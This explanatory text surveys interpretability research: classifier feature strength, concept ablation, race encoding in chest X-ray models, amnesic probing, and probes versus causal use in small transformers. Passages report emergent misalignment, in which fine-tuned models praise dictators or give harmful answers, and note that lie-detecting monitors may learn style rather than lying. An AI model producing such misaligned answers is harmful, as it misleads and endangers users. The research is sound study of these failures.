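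To see which features win such contests, the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 features, including all capitals, a confident tone and lying. These gave 663 usable pairs. For features A and B, they took the two kinds of passage on which the features disagree and measured how strongly the classifier sided with A, in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities). A value of 0 means that it favoured neither, and 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1. They called the average *D*(A, B) and looked for one number *s* per feature, its *feature strength*, such that

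*D*(A, B) ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

The strengths work similarly to chess ratings. Strengths fitted without a given pair predicted its winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes.

Language and text with letters swapped for digits were among the strongest features. Lying, flattering agreement with a user's false claim, and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for anyone training a monitor to catch lies, because if the lies in the training data also share a style, the monitor may learn the style.

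For probes, a short calculation explains the result. Suppose feature A shifts a passage's average activations by *u*, feature B shifts them by *v*, and *m* is the midpoint. The two training classes lie at *m* + (*u* + *v*)/2 and *m* − (*u* + *v*)/2, so a simple probe uses the direction *u* + *v*. A passage with A but not B lies at *m* + (*u* − *v*)/2, and its score relative to the midpoint is

(*u* + *v*)·(*u* − *v*)/2 = (‖*u*‖² − ‖*v*‖²)/2

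The probe's output therefore depends on whichever feature changes the activations more, even though the activations encode both. The measured strengths for probes matched this pattern well.

Fine-tuned models fitted it less well and were easier to redirect. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards that feature but hardly affected a probe. Adding one of the missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, produced correct answers on the other combination in 69% of pairs. This generally failed when the two features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7.

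A feature's strength also depends partly on how it is paired with other features. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but it learned confidence when the researchers swapped the moods. Some individual figures may be unreliable, since AI wrote the passages and much of the code, and the researchers only spot-checked them.

### Removing a direction during training

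Refitting the last layer requires examples that break the correlation. Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2025 for cases where a researcher can identify the unwanted concept but has no such examples. In *concept ablation fine-tuning*, the researcher finds a direction *d* of length 1 for the concept and removes it from the activations at every step of training:

*a* ← *a* − (*a*·*d*)*d*

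The model then has to fit the training data some other way. If *d* were the language direction in the experiment above, the obvious remaining cue would be the presence of code. But if the language and code directions overlap, subtracting *d* also removes part of the signal for code. This method removes the direction during training, unlike the method in a later section, which removes gender features from an occupation classifier that has already been trained.

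In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) also tested concept ablation on *emergent misalignment*, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as praise for dictators. After ordinary fine-tuning, a coding model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, excluding incoherent ones. Concept ablation reduced this to 0.5% with directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and to 2.4% with directions from a sparse autoencoder.

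The model also learned its task less well with ablation, writing insecure code 84.8% and 87.3% of the time with the two kinds, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that deleting a concept also deletes legitimate uses of it, and that the method needs labels for a concept that nobody may have anticipated. Their alternative leaves the activations alone. It fine-tunes the model once, finds the dominant pattern in the weight changes, and then starts again while blocking changes along that pattern. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers and had a task score of 92.3%.

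Ablation has also worked less well elsewhere. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic shifts its activations in a way that reveals the topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an attempt to prevent this in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters by ablating five directions during training, but the shift became only modestly weaker.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a much larger effect in a model with 14 billion parameters, but also a larger side effect. Nadaf had the model read identical answers after instructions describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions. Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of answers to general questions misaligned. Removing the directions throughout training reduced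 this to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0.000.

Part of that fall follows from the scoring, because Nadaf derived both measures from the same ratings of how well aligned the answers were. It may also be that giving reckless advice on one subject draws on the same internal concept as recklessness in general. The concept would then be part of the task, unlike the water behind a gull, which is only context, and a model could not learn the task without that concept.

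## Patient race in chest X-ray models

Neural networks can accurately predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists do not expect to see it there. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays from American hospitals to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The researchers used self-reported race because they regard race as a social category, not a biological one.

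They measured accuracy with the *AUC*, the same kind of ranking measure as in the hummingbird and feeder test. For Black patients, the AUC is the chance that a random X-ray from a Black patient gets a higher "Black" score than a random X-ray from a patient who isn't Black, so guessing gives 0.5. The networks reached 0.94 to 0.99 on new X-rays from the collection they had trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two collections. Other networks could predict race from chest CT scans and, less accurately, from mammograms (0.81).

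The researchers then tested possible explanations. If a network were recognising race from body build, for example, then build alone should predict race well.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | up to 0.65 |
| X-rays of patients with no disease finding | 0.95 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |

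Race was also predictable from X-rays taken on a single type of equipment or at a single hospital, and usually from only a ninth of the image. It remained predictable after a filter had removed so much that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray.

These tests rule out simple explanations better than complicated ones. A disease label is a crude summary of what an X-ray shows, so even if the label predicts race only weakly, the disease's appearance in the image may predict it better. After training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, a model predicted race with an AUC of 0.75, which is well above chance but well below the usual figures.

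Later work suggests that models can recognise race partly from how the X-rays were taken. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, could predict race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without knowing where the pixels were. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings contribute, including the view (the direction from which the machine takes the image). In heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks predicted race less accurately, did worse at other institutions, and seemed to rely on known correlates of race.

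### Why a probe cannot settle the question

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays wrongly called patients healthy (*underdiagnosis*) more often in some groups, including Black patients. Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's race. They wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race, but they did not test whether a network trained to diagnose disease uses race to make its diagnoses.

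Training a probe to predict race from a disease model's representations would not show whether the model uses race, because race is correlated with features that help predict disease. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, Black patients are on average 56 years old and White patients 64. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, appears in 33% of Black patients' scans and 41% of White patients' scans. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, the figures for effusion are 16% and 27%. A probe could therefore predict race better than chance from a model that encodes only age and effusion.

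Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained race probes on several frozen networks. On a disease model trained on CheXpert, the probe's AUC was 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. It was 0.77 to 0.79 both on a disease model trained only on White patients, which had no differences between races to learn from, and on a network trained only on the everyday photos of ImageNet. Even on a network with random weights, it was 0.67 to 0.75. General-purpose image features preserve enough of the X-ray for a new classifier to find race in them, so the probe's success reveals almost nothing about what the network learned from diagnosing disease.

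### Matching the patients

Glocker and colleagues next asked how much of the difference in errors came from differences between the patients. They set one threshold for all patients, at which 20% of those without a given label would wrongly receive it. They then resampled the test X-rays, drawing some more than once, so that the racial groups had equal size, similar ages and equal disease rates.

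A model that makes no use of race can still underdiagnose one racial group more often than another if the groups differ in age. Suppose such a model wrongly labels as healthy 30% of sick patients under 50 and 15% of older sick patients. If 40% of sick Black patients and 20% of sick White patients are under 50, the model underdiagnoses 21% of sick Black patients and 18% of sick White patients. The gap disappears when the two groups have the same mix of ages.

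The results differed between the two labels that the researchers studied.

| | CheXpert, original | CheXpert, matched | MIMIC-CXR, original | MIMIC-CXR, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients called healthy, White | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Sick patients called healthy, Black | 23% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| Effusions detected, White | 77% | 78% | 84% | 85% |
| Effusions detected, Black | 71% | 72% | 79% | 80% |

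Matching nearly eliminated the gap in underdiagnosis, so race need not have played any part in it. The gap still affects patients, because a hospital's patients are not a matched sample. Matching made no difference for effusion. In CheXpert, the model was slightly worse at ranking patients with effusion above those without it when the patients were Black (AUC 0.85) than when they were White (0.87). In MIMIC-CXR, its ranking was slightly better for Black patients (0.90, compared with 0.89), so the missed effusions there came from lower scores for Black patients in general.

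To test whether race contributed to this, the researchers trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of a probe on the disease model, but it detected disease no better than the disease model did. Information about race apparently did not help with diagnosis, and the disease model encoded race less strongly than it could have.

They also looked at the four directions along which each network's final activations varied most. In the disease model, the first direction separated sick patients from healthy ones, and the racial groups mostly overlapped along it. In the combined network, disease was clearest in the second direction, and race in the third and fourth. These directions are perpendicular, so moving along one leaves a patient's position on the others unchanged. One would expect race and disease to appear in different directions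 if the network kept them apart.

However, the networks' final scores for effusion still differed between Black and White patients in statistical tests. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, but warned that their method could miss weak connections. Matching also cannot correct wrong labels. If doctors had systematically missed a disease in one group, a model that made the same mistakes would be scored as correct on the test set.

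In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker and colleagues repeated the inspection on a *foundation model*, a general-purpose network that others adapt to particular tasks. Its activations differed more between races and between sexes than the disease model's did.

### Turning the encoding up and down

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly a model encodes an attribute and measured the effect on its fairness. They worked mainly with age, which is a harder case than race because age affects the risk of many diseases, so using it can be justified. They therefore counted an effect of age as a shortcut only if it made the model less fair without considerably improving its accuracy.

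Their network has a shared body and two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. In outline, each training step changes the weights θ of the shared body by

θ ← θ − η(∇*L*(disease) + λ∇*L*(age))

Here *L* is the error on each task, ∇*L* lists how each weight affects it, and η is again the step size. With λ = 0, the body learns only from the disease task. A positive λ pushes it to encode age more strongly, and a negative λ pushes it to discard information about age. Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks, five for each of 25 values of λ.

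Each network was then frozen, and a linear probe for age was trained on its activations. For the ordinary effusion model, the average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age.

The measure of unfairness was the average steepness of two fitted curves, which showed how the model's rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with patients' age. A steepness of 0.01 corresponds to performance changing by roughly 10% per decade of life. If models that encode age more strongly are also less fair, this suggests that they use age as a shortcut.

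The researchers tried this on three versions of one X-ray dataset. In the original, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. They dropped some patients to widen this difference to 11.2 years in a second version and to remove it in a third. The table gives the rank correlation between the probe's error and unfairness. A larger error means weaker encoding, so a negative value means that unfairness tends to rise as encoding gets stronger, which points to a shortcut.

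| Training data | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Age difference widened | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Age difference removed | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The method therefore found a strong shortcut where the researchers had created one, and none where they had removed the cause. They also compared networks from the second and third versions that encoded age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by an average of 47% per decade of age in networks trained on the widened data, and by 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data. Measuring how well these networks encoded age could not have revealed which ones were unfair.

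Brown and colleagues applied the same test to race, using a model that detects enlarged hearts in CheXpert. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair between Black and White patients (correlation 0.469, positive here because a higher AUC means stronger encoding). Some networks with weaker encoding were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

A model for skin conditions gave a different result. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and it often missed acne in older people. But the correlation between encoding and unfairness was only −0.177 (*p* = 0.07), so the researchers looked for other causes, such as acne looking different in older skin. That correlation is close to the −0.224 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data. The contrast between the two cases therefore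 depends heavily on the significance threshold, and the planted shortcut is much better evidence that the method works.

Unlike ablation, which tests one finished model, shortcut testing trains many new ones, and each can learn a different way to detect the disease. Its result therefore applies to a combination of data and training method, and Brown and colleagues say the test shows whether a shortcut is present but not how strong it is. A negative λ may also remove signs of disease that resemble signs of age. On the original effusion data, the networks with the weakest encoding of age were slightly fairer but less accurate overall.

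### Fairness at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same relationship on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race and effusion, 0.82 for age and the label "no finding", and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (air around the lung).

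Yang and colleagues interpret these correlations as confirmation that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlations fit that interpretation, but a training setting can affect encoding and fairness separately, which could also produce them. Yang and colleagues also didn't match the groups for age when measuring the gaps. Matching for age nearly eliminated one of the racial gaps in Glocker and colleagues' study.

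Methods that discourage shortcuts, including group DRO and a form of gradient-reversal training like Brown and colleagues', closed fairness gaps on new patients from MIMIC-CXR with little loss of accuracy. These improvements often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and attribute tested, the models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were less fair on outside data, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak. Only one of the five outside datasets records race, so the outside evidence about race comes from a single hospital.

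On average, the models that encoded an attribute least had smaller fairness gaps on datasets other than MIMIC-CXR than the models that were fairest on that dataset. A hospital could choose the model that encodes the attribute least without knowing whether the model relies on it.

### Removing race from finished networks

Two studies from 2026 removed demographic information from the activations of frozen foundation models and trained new disease classifiers on what remained. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used six networks and 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each attribute, the study subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from that attribute. The table shows how well a probe could predict three of the attributes before the subtraction, and how much the average AUC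 for detecting ten findings fell after it.

| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Loss in detecting findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The loss depended much more on how closely an attribute was associated with the findings than on how well a probe could predict it. The small loss for race shows that its linear trace adds almost nothing to the rest of the activations. It does not show that the original classifier ignored race, because the new classifier could learn to use something correlated with race instead. More complex probes could also still predict race after its linear trace was removed (AUC 0.91).

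Kim and colleagues also found that removing race barely changed the gap in AUC between racial groups, which was 0.070 instead of 0.071. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the removal subtracts the same list of numbers *m* from the activations of every Black patient. If a classifier scores patients by *w*·*a*, all their scores change by *w*·*m*, so the ranking among Black patients and their AUC stay the same, however much the classifier relied on race. Retraining can change *w*, but a small effect on AUC was likely anyway. Shifting all of one group's scores would instead change its error rates at a fixed threshold, which is where Glocker and colleagues found their differences.

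Askari and Golnari (2026) did measure such error rates in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. Using the CheXpert dataset, they removed the linear traces of age, sex and race together from two foundation models. The table shows how much more often the disease classifiers underdiagnosed one group than a reference group.

| Gap in underdiagnosis | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
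|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Black compared with White patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The drop for young patients was consistent across three repetitions. The racial gap in BiomedCLIP also halved, but the uncertainty range included no change. Even if the gap did narrow, removing age could have caused it, since Black patients in CheXpert are younger.

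Changing the X-rays before training gives similarly mixed results. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. On data from another hospital, this lowered the AUC of a race probe from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected diagnosis. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between races fell from 0.078 to 0.068. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the probe's AUC further, to 0.566, but left the difference between races at 0.079, about the same as with the full images.

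The evidence that chest X-ray models use demographic information is stronger for age than for race. Both shortcut testing and erasure changed the errors that depend on age. For race, the best evidence is Brown and colleagues' finding that, for enlarged hearts, models that encoded race more strongly during training tended to be less fair. None of these experiments changed race while holding age, disease and the way the X-ray was taken constant.

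### Generating the same X-ray with a different race

In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to test whether disease models use a patient's race. The generator encodes an X-ray, removes information about the patient's self-reported race, and produces a new version for a different race. A statistical test then checks whether a trained disease model gives different predictions for the two versions. On CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the test detected about 96% of strongly biased models and raised a false alarm for about 15% of the least biased ones.

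The method assumes that the generator can change race in an X-ray without changing anything else. If Black and White patients in the training data differ in age or X-ray view, the generator may change those too, just as a generator added cars when asked for bicycles. A change in the diagnosis would then show that the model uses race or something correlated with it, such as the patient's age.

The same approach is easier to check when the attribute is visible. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained effusion classifiers on data with ten levels of correlation between the view and the disease, then generated each test X-ray as it would look from the other view. Comparing the classifiers' predictions on the original and generated images revealed shortcuts that were not apparent from ordinary accuracy figures. A radiologist can judge from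 a generated image whether the view has changed and the effusion has not. Radiologists cannot make the same check for race, because they cannot see race in an X-ray.

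## Grammar, brackets and counting: what probes can read and what the model uses

A chest X-ray model trained only on White patients still encoded race. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) had already found the same pattern in networks that process sentences.

Their networks took two sentences and classified whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To test whether such a network encodes tense because the task requires it, the researchers kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training examples in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense is constant in this set, so it cannot help a network classify the pairs. For comparison, they trained a second network on an equally large set of ordinary examples. They repeated this for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table gives the accuracy of probes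 on one of the four network designs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from ready-made word vectors, the lists of numbers that represented each word at the start of training. When training started from random vectors instead, the accuracy of the tense probe fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The remaining information still did not depend on the task, as probes scored 63.8% after ordinary training and 63.1% after past-tense training with random vectors.

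In an artificial version of the task, networks had to compare the first letters of two strings of *a*s and *b*s. A random half of the strings also contained a *c*. A probe detected the *c* well above chance, although the *c* was irrelevant to the answer. Smaller networks encoded less of this irrelevant information.

Past-tense training gives a network no reason to use tense, but no reason to discard it either.

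### Erasing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed erasing everything a linear probe can read about a property and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. They tried this on BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in hidden words.

They first train a linear probe, with weights *W*, to predict a property such as part of speech from the activations of BERT's last layer. They then remove the part of the activations *a* that affects the probe's output, so that *Wa* = 0 and the probe gives every word the same scores. A new probe can usually still predict the property from other directions, so they train another, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they have BERT predict words from what is left.

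Removing hundreds of directions could damage any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the correct labels for the property back to the model and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

The table shows results for four of the six properties tested. The input in these experiments included the word BERT had to predict, so its original accuracy was 94%.

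| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe detected fairly well whether a word starts a phrase (always guessing the more common answer would score 59%), yet erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing part of speech lowered the model's score by about 32 points, compared with 4 for erasing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much erasure hurt performance, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

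The errors were also the kind we would expect if BERT had lost information about part of speech. In a version of the experiment that hid the target word, erasing this information lowered accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

The result for phrases applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and erased phrase boundaries from the middle layers, predictions got somewhat worse. BERT may use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it by the last one.

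Neither control accounts for co-occurring context. Suppose we erased "hand" from phone classifier A, which stores only whether there is a phone. The two labels are identical in the training photos, so this would erase the information about phones, and accuracy would fall to chance. If A had many other activations, removing a random direction would do little harm. Giving back the "hand" labels would restore perfect accuracy on photos of the same kind. The experiment would therefore pass both controls, and we would wrongly conclude that A uses hands. Elazar and colleagues warn that their probes may rely on anything that correlates with the label.

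### Erasing less

The method's other weakness is that it removes too many directions, in this case 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and found that accuracy fell to 8.7% when they removed grammatical relations, but to 4.7% when they removed random directions. By the method's own standard, this gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

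They then tried two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other words to the average activation of words with that label. For grammatical relations, it removed 41 directions instead of 779. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. The second method, LEACE, reduced accuracy to 86.8%. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, or something closely correlated with them, but accuracy falls by 7 to 15 points rather than 85.

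*LEACE* (2023) contains a proof of what linear erasure requires. A linear probe trained with a standard loss can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every label. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

*a* ← *a* − *W*⁺*PW*(*a* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the overall average. *W* now stands for a rescaling that gives all directions equal variance and removes correlations between them, *P* picks out the directions in which the labels' averages differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for a property with two values.

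Two classes can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. Suppose a unit is always 0 for verbs, while for nouns it is 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would not change the unit. But a later layer that squares the unit's value can separate nouns from verbs perfectly. Even without squaring, a random noun has a lower value than a random verb two times out of three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that the guarantee covers the probe's average loss, not how well a score ranks the examples.

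Because LEACE does so little damage, researchers can apply it to each layer of a model in turn. In LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, erasing part of speech at every layer raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also removes all the linear information raised the error to 3.24, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how much else the method disturbs.

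Swapping a property's value may be a better test than erasing the property. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) scored interventions on BERT by how completely they changed the grammatical number of a sentence's subject and how little they changed the number of a nearby noun. Methods that turned singular into plural did better in every layer than methods that tried to remove number, but no method did well in all layers.

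### Probe scores and grammar tests in 32 models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models make fewer grammatical mistakes if their grammar is easier for probes to read. They studied 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Their probes recover a sentence's *dependency tree*, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dogs near the gate bark", for instance, a link joins "dogs" and "bark", although "gate" is closer to the verb. The main probe learns a linear map *B* such that

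‖*B*(*aᵢ* − *aⱼ*)‖²

is close to the number of links between words *i* and *j* in the tree. Its score is the share of the true links that it recovers. A second probe is a variant of the first, and a third predicts which word each word depends on.

The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, such as "The dogs near the gate barks." A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

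Models whose main probe recovered 10 percentage points more of the links scored only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average, which was not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.12). For the third probe, the difference was zero. When Agarwal and colleagues looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found a significant relationship only for words such as "herself", which have to agree with an earlier noun, and only with two of the three probes. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word meanings, with no information about sentence structure, predicted how well models handled irregular word forms.

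The relationship was also weak within individual models. For four difficult sets, the researchers checked whether the probe found the link that decides the pair, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40% to 60% of the sentences.

Probe accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for a grammar test. The study compared scores without changing any activations, so it does not show that the models ignore sentence structure. If all 32 models encode structure well enough to use it, the differences between them could come from something else, such as vocabulary. A weak relationship between the scores would also be hard to detect with only 32 models.

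### Matching brackets

The correct procedure for matching brackets is simple, whereas nobody knows exactly which computation a model should perform on an English sentence. After "( [ { } ]", the only closing bracket that can come next is ")", because "(" is the most recently opened bracket that hasn't been closed. Programmers call this bracket the *top of the stack*.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to continue such sequences, which had 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, keep a list of activations for each position in the text. A mechanism called *attention* lets each position take in a weighted mix of information from other positions. The transformers in this study had two layers, with one attention mechanism in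 each.

The top of the stack was easier to read than the *depth* (how many brackets are open) or the *distance* between two brackets in the tree formed by the nested pairs. At a closing bracket, the second layer placed about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Probe predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values for depth and 0.35 for distance.

Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on pairs at least 10 positions apart by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. Removing the depth direction from the activations had almost no effect. Removing two directions for distance also had almost no effect, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the networks use the top of the stack, and that depth and distance can be read from the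 activations but are not used.

The evidence about the top of the stack is strong, but its contrast with the other quantities is less clear than it looks, because the researchers blocked attention to test the top of the stack and removed directions to test the others. When they removed the top of the stack as a direction, as they had done with depth, the effect was again much smaller than that of blocking attention, even though a probe could read this direction with 100% accuracy. The difference in effects therefore depended partly on the intervention, not just on the quantity.

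The depth and distance probes also read the output of the final layer, after attention has retrieved the opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed probe directions from the calculation that decides where attention goes, attention to the matching bracket fell by 78 percentage points or more. They acknowledge that attention probably uses the information the probes read. Finally, their accuracy score covers only the choice of closing bracket, for which depth is irrelevant. Depth would matter for deciding whether the sequence can end, since it can end only when no brackets are open.

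The mechanism also varied between networks. One network trained from a different random start did the matching in its first layer. A version of the experiment used English sentences in which a verb had to agree with a subject several words earlier. Blocking the link from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of the four networks. In the fourth, accuracy fell to chance only when the link was blocked in both layers.

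### Finding a digit

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested an expected calculation more directly. Their transformers receive a number *N*, a base *B* and a position *D*, and have to give the digit at that position when *N* is written in base *B*:

*y* = ⌊*N*/*B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod *B*" means taking the remainder after dividing by *B*. For *N* = 500, *B* = 7 and *D* = 2, *B*ᴰ is 49. Dividing 500 by 49 gives about 10.2, which rounds down to 10, and dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. This matches 500 written in base 7, which is 1313, with a 3 in position 2 (counting from 0 on the right).

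Three ten-layer networks gave the right answer 99.83% of the time on combinations of *N* and *B* that they had not seen in training. Linear probes suggested that the networks followed the formula. At the position where the network reads *D*, a probe explained nearly all the variation in *B*ᴰ and 96% of the variation in *N*/*B*ᴰ. A linear function of *N*, *B* and *D* explained only 25% and 50%, respectively.

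As with race in X-rays, the probes also did surprisingly well on networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as on trained networks.

Darade and Thorat used activation patching to test whether the model uses the quotient *N*/*B*ᴰ from the position of *D*. In every layer, they replaced the information that the output positions take in from that position with the corresponding information from a second prompt. If the position of *D* supplies the quotient, patching from a prompt with a different *N* or *B* should change the answer.

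| What differs in the second prompt | Original answer | Second prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100% | 0% |
| *B* | 100% | 0% |
| *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore take only *D* from there. This is better evidence than an ablation that has no effect, because the same intervention changed nearly every answer when *D* differed, which shows that it worked. A search for the connections that the networks need also supports this, as it found that information about *N*, *B* and *D* travels to the output mostly along separate routes. The networks still answered 93.4% of the questions correctly with only a fifth of the possible connections left in place.

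Darade and Thorat showed that the quotient readable at the position of *D* does not produce the answer. The networks could still calculate the quotient at the output positions, using something like the formula, because Darade and Thorat did not work out how those positions combine the three inputs.

### Used, but hard to read

The reverse mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a white background. The network divides the image into square tiles and keeps a list of activations, called a *token*, for each tile. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the others and supplies the answer. The network has 12 layers and counted up to ten shapes without error.

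One experiment used an image with two shapes, A and B, and a copy without B. The researchers copied the middle-layer token for shape A from the network's run on the first image into its run on the second. This changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though shape A is in the same place in both images. Copying the token in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1.

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the number of shapes from single tokens, and compared the two kinds of result.

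| | Probe for the count | Effect of copying the token |
|---|---|---|
| Shape token, middle layers | Weak | Changes the answer |
| Shape token, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token, middle layers | Around 90% or above | None |
| CLS token, final layers | Around 90% or above | Changes the answer |

The architecture explains part of the table. The answer comes from the CLS token, so after the last attention step the shape tokens can't affect the answer, however readable they are. In the middle layers, later attention steps can still overwrite a copied CLS token. Huang and Chang offer a similar account but call it preliminary.

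The first row is harder to explain. The probe may be trained to read the wrong information. The two images differ only in shape B, so the token for A might encode "there is another shape" rather than the total. That would be enough to change the answer from 1 to 2, but it would not help a probe tell six shapes from seven. This explanation fits a further experiment, in which copying one token from an image with three shapes into an image with one raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

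The probe may also have had too little data. It learned from 750 shape tokens, one per training image, and each token has 768 activations. With so few examples, a linear probe can fit accidental patterns and miss a weak signal that the network, after far more training, can use.

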